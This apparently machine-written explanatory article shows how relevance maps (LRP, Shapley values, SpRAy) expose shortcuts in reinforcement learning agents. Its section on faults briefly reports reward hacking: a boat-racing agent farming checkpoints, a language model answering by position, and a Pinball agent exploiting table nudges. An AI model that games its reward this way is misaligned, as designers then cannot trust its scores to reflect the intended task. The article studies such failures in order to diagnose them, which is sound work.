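# Detecting and correcting shortcuts in reinforcement learning agents with relevance analysis

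## What a shortcut is, and why a high score can hide one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding it for good results. A trained agent can earn a high score by basing its decisions on something that merely accompanied success during training, and it fails when that thing changes. Researchers call such a decision rule a shortcut. Relevance analysis is a family of methods that quantify how much each part of an agent's input contributed to a decision. People use it to find shortcuts and, when they build it into training, to discourage them.

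*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the usual definitions of the basic terms. At each step the agent is in a state, which is a list of features, such as the position of a ball or the colour of every pixel on a screen. If the agent sees only part of the state, that part is its observation. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward, a single number that grades what just happened. The policy, π, is the rule that turns states into actions. For each state, it may name one action or give each action a probability. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game.

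Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward the agent collects. Two estimates help find this policy. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. In large problems, neural networks compute the policy, the values or both, so we cannot directly see what a decision depended on.

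### Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

The field's stock example of a shortcut is Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and a commission that examined the act in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then alternated questions whose answer the questioner knew with questions whose answer nobody present knew, a precaution that earlier examiners had neglected. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reported that when Hans had to tap out the number on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if nobody did. Large blinders had a similar effect, with Hans getting 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

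The cue was the questioner's posture. Hans started tapping when questioners bent forward slightly to watch his hoof, and stopped when they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head at the right count. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Von Osten had cheated nobody. Hans had received bread and carrots for being right, and had found an easier way to earn them than working out the answers.

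*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) defines them in terms of input features. A correlation between the right answer and a feature irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it is spurious, however strong, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decision on such a correlation.

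*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut formally. The paper studies robots that learn from demonstrations, without reward, but its definition also applies to reinforcement learning. The observation X = (U, Z) consists of U, the visual information that the task requires, and Z, an irrelevant cue. T is the task that a spoken or written instruction names, and A is the action. In training, the task and the cue go together, so I(T; Z) > 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one reveals about the other. The intended policy is π(A | U, T), while the shortcut policy is π(A | U, Z), which uses the cue in place of the instruction. Most game-playing agents receive no instruction, but their shortcuts are similar in that Z goes along with the right action during training, and the policy uses Z where it should use U.

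Suppose training contains task A only with cue A, and task B only with cue B. A policy that follows the task and one that follows the cue then choose the same actions and earn the same score. They differ only when task A appears with cue B or the reverse, which never happens in training. Testing on held-out data does not reveal the difference if that data comes from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes around. It could have passed the first test by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

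Researchers only partly understand why a network relies on the cue when the relevant feature is also present. Steinmann and colleagues list several reasons, including that the cue may be easier to learn or less noisy in the data. The training data alone does not determine whether a model learns a shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues trained several models on the same two tasks for a simulated robot arm, with a different camera angle for each task, and then paired each instruction with the other task's angle. Some models often reached for the bowl associated with the camera angle. SmolVLA, one of the smaller models, showed no such behaviour.

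### Three faults that look alike

An agent that does the wrong thing may be relying on a spurious cue, its reward function may reward the wrong behavior, or it may not have learned to handle unfamiliar input. Each fault needs a different remedy, and relevance analysis mainly helps with the first.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows two of the three in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training a partner bot visited them in the right order, so the agent learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that took a wrong order, the agent still followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles and collecting one penalty after another, even though it could observe its own past reward. The reward function had been correct throughout; the partner's path was the spurious cue. When the researchers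 instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was plain failure, and it was milder than following the wrong bot, which brought the agent's score well below zero, whereas an idle or random agent would usually have scored 0 or 1.

The usual example of a faulty reward is the boat-racing game in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The player earns rewards at checkpoints along the course, and by Anthropic's account the agent collected those instead of finishing the race. No cue misled the agent, so a relevance map of its decisions might look perfectly sound, highlighting the boat and the checkpoints that the reward depends on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two versions of this fault: incorrect scoring, which the designer has to fix by changing the reward, and a bug in the game that the agent has found,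 which the designer has to fix in the environment.

Behaviour that looks wrong but scores well on the designer's reward function suggests a problem with the reward, while skilful behaviour that scores badly suggests that the agent is following a misleading cue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives two conditions for the second pattern: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy must match the reward in training but differ from it later. One of the paper's agents, a mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, playing the platform game CoinRun, ran past a coin to the end of the level. Agents trained without enough variety tend to memorise sequences of moves and fail under new conditions, so they need more varied training.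 Sorting cases by score is only a rough first check, because a shortcut can also make an agent act incompetently, with no visible goal.

The terms for these faults overlap more than the faults themselves do. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was correct, and the model learned to choose answers by their position. This is a shortcut by the definitions above, but writers on language models often group it with the boat example under "reward hacking".

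### Agents make their own data

Most methods for finding shortcuts began with image classifiers, and two differences affect how they apply to agents. First, a game state doesn't come with a right answer, as a training photograph does. The reward reflects the action the agent took without showing which action would have been best, and it may arrive many steps after the decision that led to it. Deciding what the agent should have relied on in a given frame therefore requires knowledge of the game. Second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one game provide far less evidence than a thousand unrelated photographs, and a pattern that appears in all of them may come from a single stretch of play.

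The deeper difference is where the data comes from. Steinmann and colleagues trace spurious correlations to two origins. Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds mostly appear in front of water. Others come from careless collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. An agent collects its data by following its policy. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that a policy can create an unplanned correlation that holds only along the paths the agent usually takes. They call this policy confounding.

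The main example is a small maze. At the start the agent sees a signal, green or purple, and must walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent sees the signal only once but always sees its location, so it doesn't need to remember the signal once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple. If it is on the green path, the signal must have been green, and location alone is enough to pick the goal.

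The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO, a common method that learns only from the current policy's own play, could no longer choose the right goal. During training, their performance on the icy maze rose at first along with their performance on the ordinary one, and began to fall only when they committed to fixed paths. DQN, a method that also learns from stored older play, stayed optimal on both mazes when its store held 100,000 experiences, but its performance on the icy maze also declined when the store held only the latest 10,000.

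The formal definition compares two expected rewards. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the network uses. The policy confounds Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same inequality holds for the prediction of the next state. The left side is the reward that follows Φ(s) in the states the policy actually visits. On the right, "do" means setting those features by hand and allowing every state that shares them, visited or not. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route earns +1. An agent that somebody places there may earn +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

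*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) quantifies the effect in a second example. An agent in a corridor must fetch a key at the left end and then open a door at the right end. It sees its location and whether it holds the key. Every training episode starts near the key, so an agent that has reached location 6, beside the door, has usually picked up the key already. The table shows how this link between being at location 6 and holding the key strengthens as the policy improves. The last two columns give the advantage of moving right, Q(s, a) − V, for a network that uses only location to estimate V.

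| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of holding the key at location 6 | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Even an agent that moves at random probably has the key when it reaches location 6, and a nearly optimal agent almost always does. The nearly optimal agent can therefore ignore whether it has the key without lowering its score, until someone starts it beside the door without the key.

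The advantage columns suggest a partial remedy, which is to scale each training update by the advantage instead of the raw action value Q. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, so under raw Q the common case gets a full-sized update every time and the rare failure gets none. The advantage gives the failure more weight than the success, over 150 times as much in the bottom row. In three small grid worlds, Suau found that agents trained with advantages coped when forced off their usual paths, while agents trained with raw Q-values did poorly. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it had failed in 2023. Suau attributes this to most versions of PPO rescaling the advantages within each batch, which removes the difference in weight. When he switched the rescaling on, agents did fail again.

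All of this evidence comes from toy worlds that the researchers built to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger ones. The problem may extend further, though, because Suau and colleagues interpret several older findings the same way, including agents that relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to tell how far through an episode they were.

Policy confounding is especially hard to detect with relevance analysis. The corridor agent has a legitimate reason to use its location, so a relevance map that highlights location looks normal. The fault is that the key has no influence on the agent's decisions, which does no harm on its usual route. States from the agent's own play are therefore the least likely to reveal the fault, even though they are the easiest to collect.

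### The order of work

To examine a suspected shortcut, an investigator first computes relevance maps, each showing how relevant every input was to a single decision. One map can mislead, so the investigator compares many of them, from different stages of play and preferably from states that the agent would not reach by itself. Anything that stands out is only a suspicion until the investigator tests it as Pfungst did, by changing the cue and watching what happens. Correction comes after the test because the right remedy depends on which fault the test finds. Finally, the investigator checks the corrected agent. An agent that has stopped tracking the opponent's paddle in the video game Pong may have picked up a different cue, or may still use the paddle in a way that the relevance map no longer shows.

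## Computing which inputs drove an action

A relevance map divides one number that a network produced, such as its score for moving a paddle up, among the inputs. This is easy when the score is a weighted sum. If f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, input i contributed wᵢxᵢ, and the bias b contributed the rest. Samek, Arras and colleagues use this simple case in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* to describe what explanations in general should do. The relevances should roughly add up to the output. They should depend on the particular input as well as on the model, since a feature may matter in one case and not in another. They should be positive for evidence in favour of the output and negative for evidence against it.

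A deep network chains many such sums together, with a nonlinear step after each, so we can no longer read each input's contribution directly from its weights. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) calculates these contributions by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

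### Passing relevance back through the layers

LRP gives every neuron a relevance and requires the relevances in each layer to add up to the same total, the output being explained:

f(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (first hidden layer) = Σ R (inputs)

This property, called conservation, doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input's share depends only on the size of its contribution, whatever the sign. The shares still add up to the total, but they all have the same sign as the output, so nothing on the screen could count as evidence against an action. LRP therefore also needs a rule for dividing a neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it.

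Suppose neuron i has activation xᵢ and connects to neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ. It sends zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ. Neuron j adds up what it receives, plus its own bias, to get zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and then applies a nonlinear function. In most networks this is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The basic rule gives neuron i the same fraction of j's relevance as it supplied of j's total:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

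Neuron i may feed several neurons, so its relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives back from each of them. If an input's contribution to a neuron has the opposite sign to the total, its share has the opposite sign to that neuron's relevance.

Suppose a tiny network scores the action "up" in Pong from two inputs, the height of the ball (3) and the height of the opponent's paddle (1). The network has two hidden neurons, A and B.

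A = ReLU(1·3 + 1·1 + 1) = 5

B = ReLU(1·3 − 1·1) = 2

score = 1·A + 2·B = 9

Working backwards from the 9, we assign A a relevance of 5 and B a relevance of 4, the amounts they supplied. A's total of 5 came from the ball (3), the paddle (1) and the bias (1), so its relevance splits the same way. B's total was 3 − 1 = 2, so its relevance of 4 splits into (3/2)·4 = 6 for the ball and (−1/2)·4 = −2 for the paddle. Altogether, the ball gets 3 + 6 = 9 and the paddle gets 1 − 2 = −1.

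The two inputs add up to 8 instead of 9, because A's bias took the remaining 1. In general, the inputs to neuron j receive

Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

When a neuron's bias has the opposite sign to its total, the inputs receive more relevance than the neuron had. Bach and colleagues note that one can spread the bias's share over the inputs. The inputs' relevance then adds up to the neuron's, but it includes the bias's contribution as well as their own.

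The missing share can matter for an agent, because a policy's bias terms might make it favour "up" whatever is on the screen. Heatmaps usually rescale relevance so that the strongest pixel has a value of 1, so a map of this policy would still have bright spots that look like reasons for the action. Comparing the sum of the relevances with the score before rescaling shows how much of the score the map leaves out.

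The basic rule also breaks down when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If they contribute 3 and −2.9, the total is 0.1, and the shares are 30 and −29 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1, the shares fall to 15 and −14.5, and the stabiliser absorbs the difference. When the total is positive, the inputs receive Rⱼ · (1 − (bⱼ + ε)/(zⱼ + ε)), so the loss is proportionally largest where the total is small. This suppresses noise from weakly activated neurons, but Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, warn that too large an ε can also damage the explanation of important features.

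A third option, the alpha-beta rule, distributes relevance separately over positive and negative contributions and weights the two parts by α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0, relevance flows back only along positive contributions. The table shows the results of all three rules on the small network, with an unrealistically large ε to make its effect visible.

| Rule | Ball | Opponent's paddle | Bias | Stabiliser |
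|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 9 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 5.85 | −0.45 | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row sums to 9, but the paddle's relevance for "up" is negative in two rows and positive in the third, where the rule leaves out the paddle's negative connection to B. Interpreting the sign of a relevance therefore requires knowing which rule produced it.

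Samek and colleagues recommend different rules for different layers. The basic rule gives noisy maps in deep networks, so they reserve it for simple functions such as the very top layers. They use the epsilon rule in the upper, fully connected layers, and rules that favour positive contributions in the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. They justify this by arguing that many of these rules approximate each neuron linearly around a reference point, and that some reference points suit a given layer better than others. This makes the choice of rule less arbitrary but does not fully determine it.

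The final sums don't show the routes that relevance took. In the example, the paddle's −1 consists of +1 through A and −2 through B. Concept relevance propagation separates these routes by sending relevance back through one hidden neuron at a time, on the idea that different neurons represent different concepts. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) apply this method to agents in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compute the relevance of each neuron in the last hidden layer, keep the neurons that account for 90% of the total, and make a separate input map for each. One map might then show the paddle helping to recognise a dangerous shot, while another shows it serving as a proxy for the ball, though a person still has to work out what each neuron responds to. Beylier and colleagues instead weight each map by its neuron's relevance and add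 the maps up to get one number per object, which merges the routes again.

### Choosing the number to explain

For an image classifier, the obvious number to explain is the score for the class it picked. A reinforcement learning agent has several numbers that could be explained, and the choice among them can produce very different relevance maps for the same decision.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied Atari agents that estimate Q(s, a) for every action and take the action with the highest estimate. They computed relevance maps for the Q-value of the chosen action. Such a map shows how much each input contributes to that value, but much of the value may come from inputs that contribute equally to every action. Suppose Q(up) = 9·lives + 1·ball and Q(down) = 9·lives, with one life left and the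 ball at 0.8. Q(up) is 9.8 and Q(down) is 9. A map of Q(up) gives 9 to the remaining life and only 0.8 to the ball, although the life adds 9 to both Q-values and so doesn't affect the choice.

Explaining the difference, Q(up) − Q(down) = 0.8, gives all the relevance to the ball. This takes little extra work because, under each of the rules above, the relevance a neuron passes down is proportional to the relevance it received, so one can compute a map for each action and subtract. The difference hides anything that raises or lowers both Q-values equally. It also depends on which actions are compared, since a cue may decide between moving up and staying still while making no difference between up and down.

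Many agents, including those trained with PPO, output a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities. The same problem arises here, since adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The map of a single score shows the evidence for that action, but not whether the same evidence also supported other actions. This matters more for agents than for classifiers. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* points out that a well-trained classifier usually gives the wrong labels a probability close to zero, while an agent may rate several actions almost equally.

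The remaining candidate is the state value V(s), which many agents estimate with a separate output. Explaining it shows why the agent expects to do well or badly, which may have little to do with why the agent acts as it does. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things one might explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of the outcome. In its noughts-and-crosses example, the agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the predicted return is zero in every state. Explaining the prediction therefore gives every square zero credit, even in a position where the agent must immediately block a winning line. Explaining the outcome instead gives the most credit to the opponent's two squares on that line.

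A feature can also influence an agent's behaviour without affecting the outcome. In another of their examples, a self-driving car follows a road sign to the right at a junction where both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length, so the sign has no effect on the return. The same feature can even contribute positively in one explanation and negatively in another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, a clue supports the agent's next guess and the outcome but lowers the predicted return, because a luckier clue would have left only one possible code.

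The difference between two action scores is usually the best target for finding shortcuts in an agent's actions. A value map of Pong may well highlight the opponent's paddle for a good reason, because the opponent's position affects who wins the point.

### Stacked frames and black pixels

A single image does not show which way a ball is moving, so agents that play from pixels often receive several frames at once. The network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied takes the last four frames, each 84 × 84 pixels, and LRP returns a relevance for each of the 28,224 input values. To draw one heatmap, they add the four relevances at each screen position. This preserves the total relevance and shows which part of the screen mattered, but it does not show which frame the relevance came from.

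Adding relevance across frames can hide an agent's use of movement. This is easiest to see with an agent that receives heights instead of pixels. Suppose its score is the ball's current height minus its height one frame earlier, and the two heights are 0.8 and 0.7. Their relevances are 0.8 and −0.7. Viewed separately, these values suggest that the agent uses movement, but their sum is only 0.1, which makes the ball seem hardly to matter. With pixel inputs, the same cancellation can erase an object that stays in one place. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which Lapuschkin and colleagues used, avoids cancellation when the starting score is positive because it produces no negative relevance. For the same reason, it cannot show the contrast between frames. Keeping one map per frame takes no further computation and is the safer default when the agent might rely on speed or direction.

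Black pixels have a value of 0, so the basic rule gives them no relevance, even if the agent depends on a part of the screen being empty. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used a different rule in the lowest layer, which divides relevance according to the squared weights and ignores the pixel values. In the game Breakout, their maps showed relevance persisting above the wall of bricks, where the agent tries to trap the ball, even while the ball was below the wall. The basic rule would have left the black parts of that area blank. However, the squared-weight rule makes the map less precise, because each neuron in the first layer spreads its relevance over the whole patch of screen it receives, whether the pixels are lit or not.

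### Gradients, perturbation and Shapley values

The gradient takes the least compute of the alternatives, since one backward pass computes it for every input. It measures sensitivity, or how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. In the small Pong network, the gradient is 3 for the ball and −1 for the paddle. These values don't measure how much each input contributed to the score, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same whether the ball is high or low. Gradients also become noisy in deep networks. Methods such as SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients reduce the noise by averaging over many passes, which takes more compute.

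Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 9 and −1, the same result as the basic LRP rule. Bassi and colleagues note that the two methods are equivalent whenever ReLU is the only nonlinearity, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the result. Other LRP rules differ from the gradient but take about as much computation as one backward pass. Samek and colleagues report computing hundreds of LRP maps per second on a graphics processor. However, the user needs access to the network's internals and a suitable rule for every type of layer.

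Perturbation methods need only the network's outputs. They alter part of the input and record how the output changes. The best-known version for agents, by Greydanus and colleagues (2018), blurs the screen at regularly spaced points and compares the policy or value before and after. As Zuo and colleagues summarize it, the relevance of a feature is proportional to the expected value of |π(s) − π(s′)|², where s′ is the altered state. Puri and colleagues (2020) refined this by removing the effect of the change on irrelevant actions, so that the resulting map covers only the action being explained. Each location requires another pass through the network, so one map of an 84-by-84 screen sampled every five pixels takes 17 × 17 = 289 passes.

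Altering one part of the input at a time can miss inputs that substitute for each other. Suppose a policy's score is the larger of the ball's height and the paddle's height, and both are 0.8. Removing either one leaves the score at 0.8, so both get zero relevance, even though the score depends only on them. A blurred or greyed-out object may also be unlike anything the agent has seen, in which case the agent's reaction to it is weak evidence of how the agent behaves in normal play.

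*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares methods of this kind on Atari agents. Zuo and colleagues later compared such methods with their own, VisionMask, in six environments. One test measured how well the highlighted regions alone lead the agent to its original action. In Super Mario Bros., the Greydanus and Puri methods both scored 16.9%, and VisionMask scored 95.9%. In a highway driving simulation, the older methods scored 92.7% and 97.6%, and VisionMask 98.1%. The test favours VisionMask because it is a network trained to find regions that reproduce the action, whereas the older methods were not designed to produce a cut-out of the screen that the agent could act on. Still, the gap in Super Mario Bros. is a good reason not to assume that the regions they highlight contain everything the agent needed.

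Shapley values deal with combinations systematically. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine revealing the features of a state to the agent one by one. Each feature gets credit for the change that its arrival causes, averaged over every possible order of arrival:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(earlier features and i) − v(earlier features)]

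Here v is the quantity we want to explain, given only those features. Beechey and colleagues show that this is the only way to divide the credit that satisfies four fairness conditions. Two of these are that the credits add up to the full change in v and that a feature that never changes v gets no credit.

The amount of computation grows very quickly, because n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The largest example in Beechey and colleagues' work is Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, which they describe as near the limit of exact computation. Screens with thousands of pixels require sampling or grouping the pixels into objects.

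Deciding what an agent would do without some of its features is difficult because the policy is only defined for complete states. Beechey and colleagues mainly use a conditional approach, which averages the policy over the states the agent visits that have the same values for the known features. The alternative, a marginal approach, fills in the missing features with values drawn at random from other states, as if the features were independent.

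The conditional approach can credit a feature that the network never uses. In the road-sign example, the car sees a right arrow only with "10 miles" and a left arrow only with "2 miles". Direction or distance alone is enough to predict the turn, so each receives 0.25, even if the car's policy ignores distance. The marginal approach gives an unused feature zero, but it may query the policy about states that cannot exist. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach for that reason, and add that neural networks rarely ignore a feature completely. However, the conditional approach looks like the wrong default for detecting shortcuts, because a spurious cue by definition occurs together with the right feature, and the analysis has to show which of the two the network uses.

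### Checking that maps depend on the network

A map can look convincing without reflecting anything the network learned, for instance by tracing the edges of objects. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test that replaces trained weights with random ones, recomputes the map and compares it with the original. They randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others fixed, and also randomised more and more layers until no trained weights remained. If the map barely changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in the trained model. A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels and checks whether the maps change.

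The popular methods Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did badly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) summarises the result: their maps did not depend on the model's parameters or training data. Both had looked good on other measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that backpropagates gradients unmodified responded to randomisation, and that the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation fell close to zero once the last layer was random.

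This gives some reason for caution about the LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which also discards negative signals during the backward pass. Anyone using the rule on an agent should run the test on that agent. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map may change with the weights and still assign relevance to the wrong input.

### Three policies with the same score

A small example shows what relevance adds to a score. Suppose an agent scores the action "up" as w₁·ball + w₂·paddle, where ball and paddle are the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, both 0.8. The table compares three policies.

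| Weights (ball, paddle) | Score | Relevance of ball | Relevance of paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the opponent always keeps its paddle level with the ball, the three policies behave identically in every state. We can then tell them apart by relevance or by the gradient, but not by their scores.

Conditional Shapley values do not distinguish the three policies. If the average height is 0.5, learning either the ball's or the paddle's height raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8, and learning the other adds nothing. Each feature therefore gets half of the 0.3 increase, or 0.15, under all three policies. Marginal Shapley values give the ball's height 0.3 and the paddle's height 0 under the first policy, the reverse under the second, and 0.15 each under the third.

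The example works well because each weight belongs to one input, and there is only one sensible way to divide a weighted sum. A deep network mixes the ball and the paddle in its hidden neurons, so the division depends on the rule, which is why the paddle's relevance changed sign in the small network. Beylier and colleagues stress that there is no true map to compare with and that different methods may disagree, so they repeat their main results with several methods. Correlated inputs add to the problem because training doesn't favor one over the other. The network may rely on both, in proportions that vary between training runs.

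An input can also have zero relevance in one state and still affect the network's output in another. The policy that takes the larger of the two heights is again an example. When the ball is at 0.80 and the paddle is at 0.79, the usual LRP treatment of a maximum assigns all the relevance to the larger input. The map therefore shows 0.8 for the ball and 0 for the paddle, which looks like the map of a policy that follows only the ball. But if the ball drops to the bottom of the screen, the score falls by just 0.01, because the policy then uses the paddle's height.

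Even a perfect division of relevance among the inputs would not show how the network used them. A map gives each input one number, but the network's output may depend only on a combination of inputs. Samek and colleagues give the product x·y as an example. Near zero, the two inputs matter only jointly, and no split between them is meaningful. Lapuschkin and colleagues concede that an ideal explanation would trace the whole causal chain from input to output, and that nobody had such an explanation.

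In Pong, relevance maps for two agents would both highlight the opponent's paddle even if the agents used it differently. One agent may move to the height of the opponent's paddle because that paddle usually follows the ball, which is a shortcut. Another may check where the opponent is so that it can aim for the open side, which is good play. To tell the agents apart, an investigator has to move the opponent's paddle while leaving the ball alone, and see whether the agent still meets the ball.

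## Comparing relevance across many states and over training

A single relevance map is a poor basis for deciding which object on the screen to move. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that early in a game nearly all the relevance was on the ball. The paddle became strongly relevant only briefly, when the ball was falling and close to it. An investigator who looked only at a map from a frame with the ball in mid-air might conclude that the agent ignored its paddle, even though a map from just before a hit would show the paddle as strongly relevant.

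Beylier and colleagues describe the usual practice as computing heatmaps for one trained agent on a few frames and then working out its strategy by eye. This makes it easy to invent explanations afterwards, because almost any highlighted area in a game has some plausible use. They cite Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), who found that researchers had verified only 7% of interpretability claims by experiment.

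Choosing frames by a fixed rule removes some of this freedom. One candidate is a measure that Lapuschkin and colleagues used to see when an agent's choice matters:

Δq = (q_max − q_min) / q_max

Here q_max and q_min are the highest and lowest Q-values among the available actions. For a fully trained Breakout agent, Δq was close to zero in most frames and jumped when a falling ball reached the height at which the agent had to act. A map from a frame where Δq is near zero explains a choice that hardly mattered. Even a good rule for choosing frames can leave thousands of maps, so investigators need a way to condense them, such as grouping similar maps or adding up the relevance of each object.

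### Grouping maps that look alike

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts relevance maps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each.

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of one class, or for every frame of a game.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
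3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the k maps most like it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, L = D − W, where W contains the weights and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links each map has. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups.
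5. Assign the maps to groups with a standard clustering algorithm, and look at examples from each group.

Suppose three of five maps are all linked to one another, and the other two are linked only to each other. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group. Real maps rarely form completely separate groups. If we add a weak link of weight 0.1 between the groups, the second eigenvalue rises to about 0.08, but the third stays near 2. The jump between them, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. When groups overlap heavily, no clear gap remains. Very small groups are also easy to miss, because a group with k or fewer members always has links to maps outside it.

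The clustering uses relevance maps because a model can use different parts of images that look alike. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered photographs of horses directly, the clusters reflected the scenes' colours and layout. Clustering one classifier's relevance maps instead grouped them by what the classifier had used to recognise the horse.

### Source tags, padding and a pinball table

Those photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically. The two did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. But the Fisher vector classifier relied on a source tag, a line of copyright text near the bottom left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures.

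SpRAy found four strategies in that classifier's maps: detecting a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. When the researchers edited the tag out of a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the deep network.

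People had already found the tag by inspecting heatmaps, so this result shows that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. SpRAy also found the deep network's shortcut for aeroplanes, which a manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes had missed. The network's maps for aeroplanes had unusually large eigengaps, and one small group of them had strong relevance along the top and bottom edges. The network required square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture by copying its border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands.

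They checked this by padding the pictures in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most, while sky-blue padding lowered it much less. Plain padding also raised the aeroplane score for pictures of other things, especially when it was at the top and bottom. Still, most of the relevance was on the aeroplanes themselves, so the network did not depend mainly on the padding.

The tag, the hurdles and the padding are all spurious cues, but in the Atari game Video Pinball the shortcut was a strategy. An agent with an above-human score had learned to play entirely by nudging the table, and its relevance maps never highlighted the flippers. The agent steered the ball through one scoring element exactly four times, which earned an extra ball, and then moved it to another element that it could trigger repeatedly. It never nudged hard enough to incur the game's tilt penalty.

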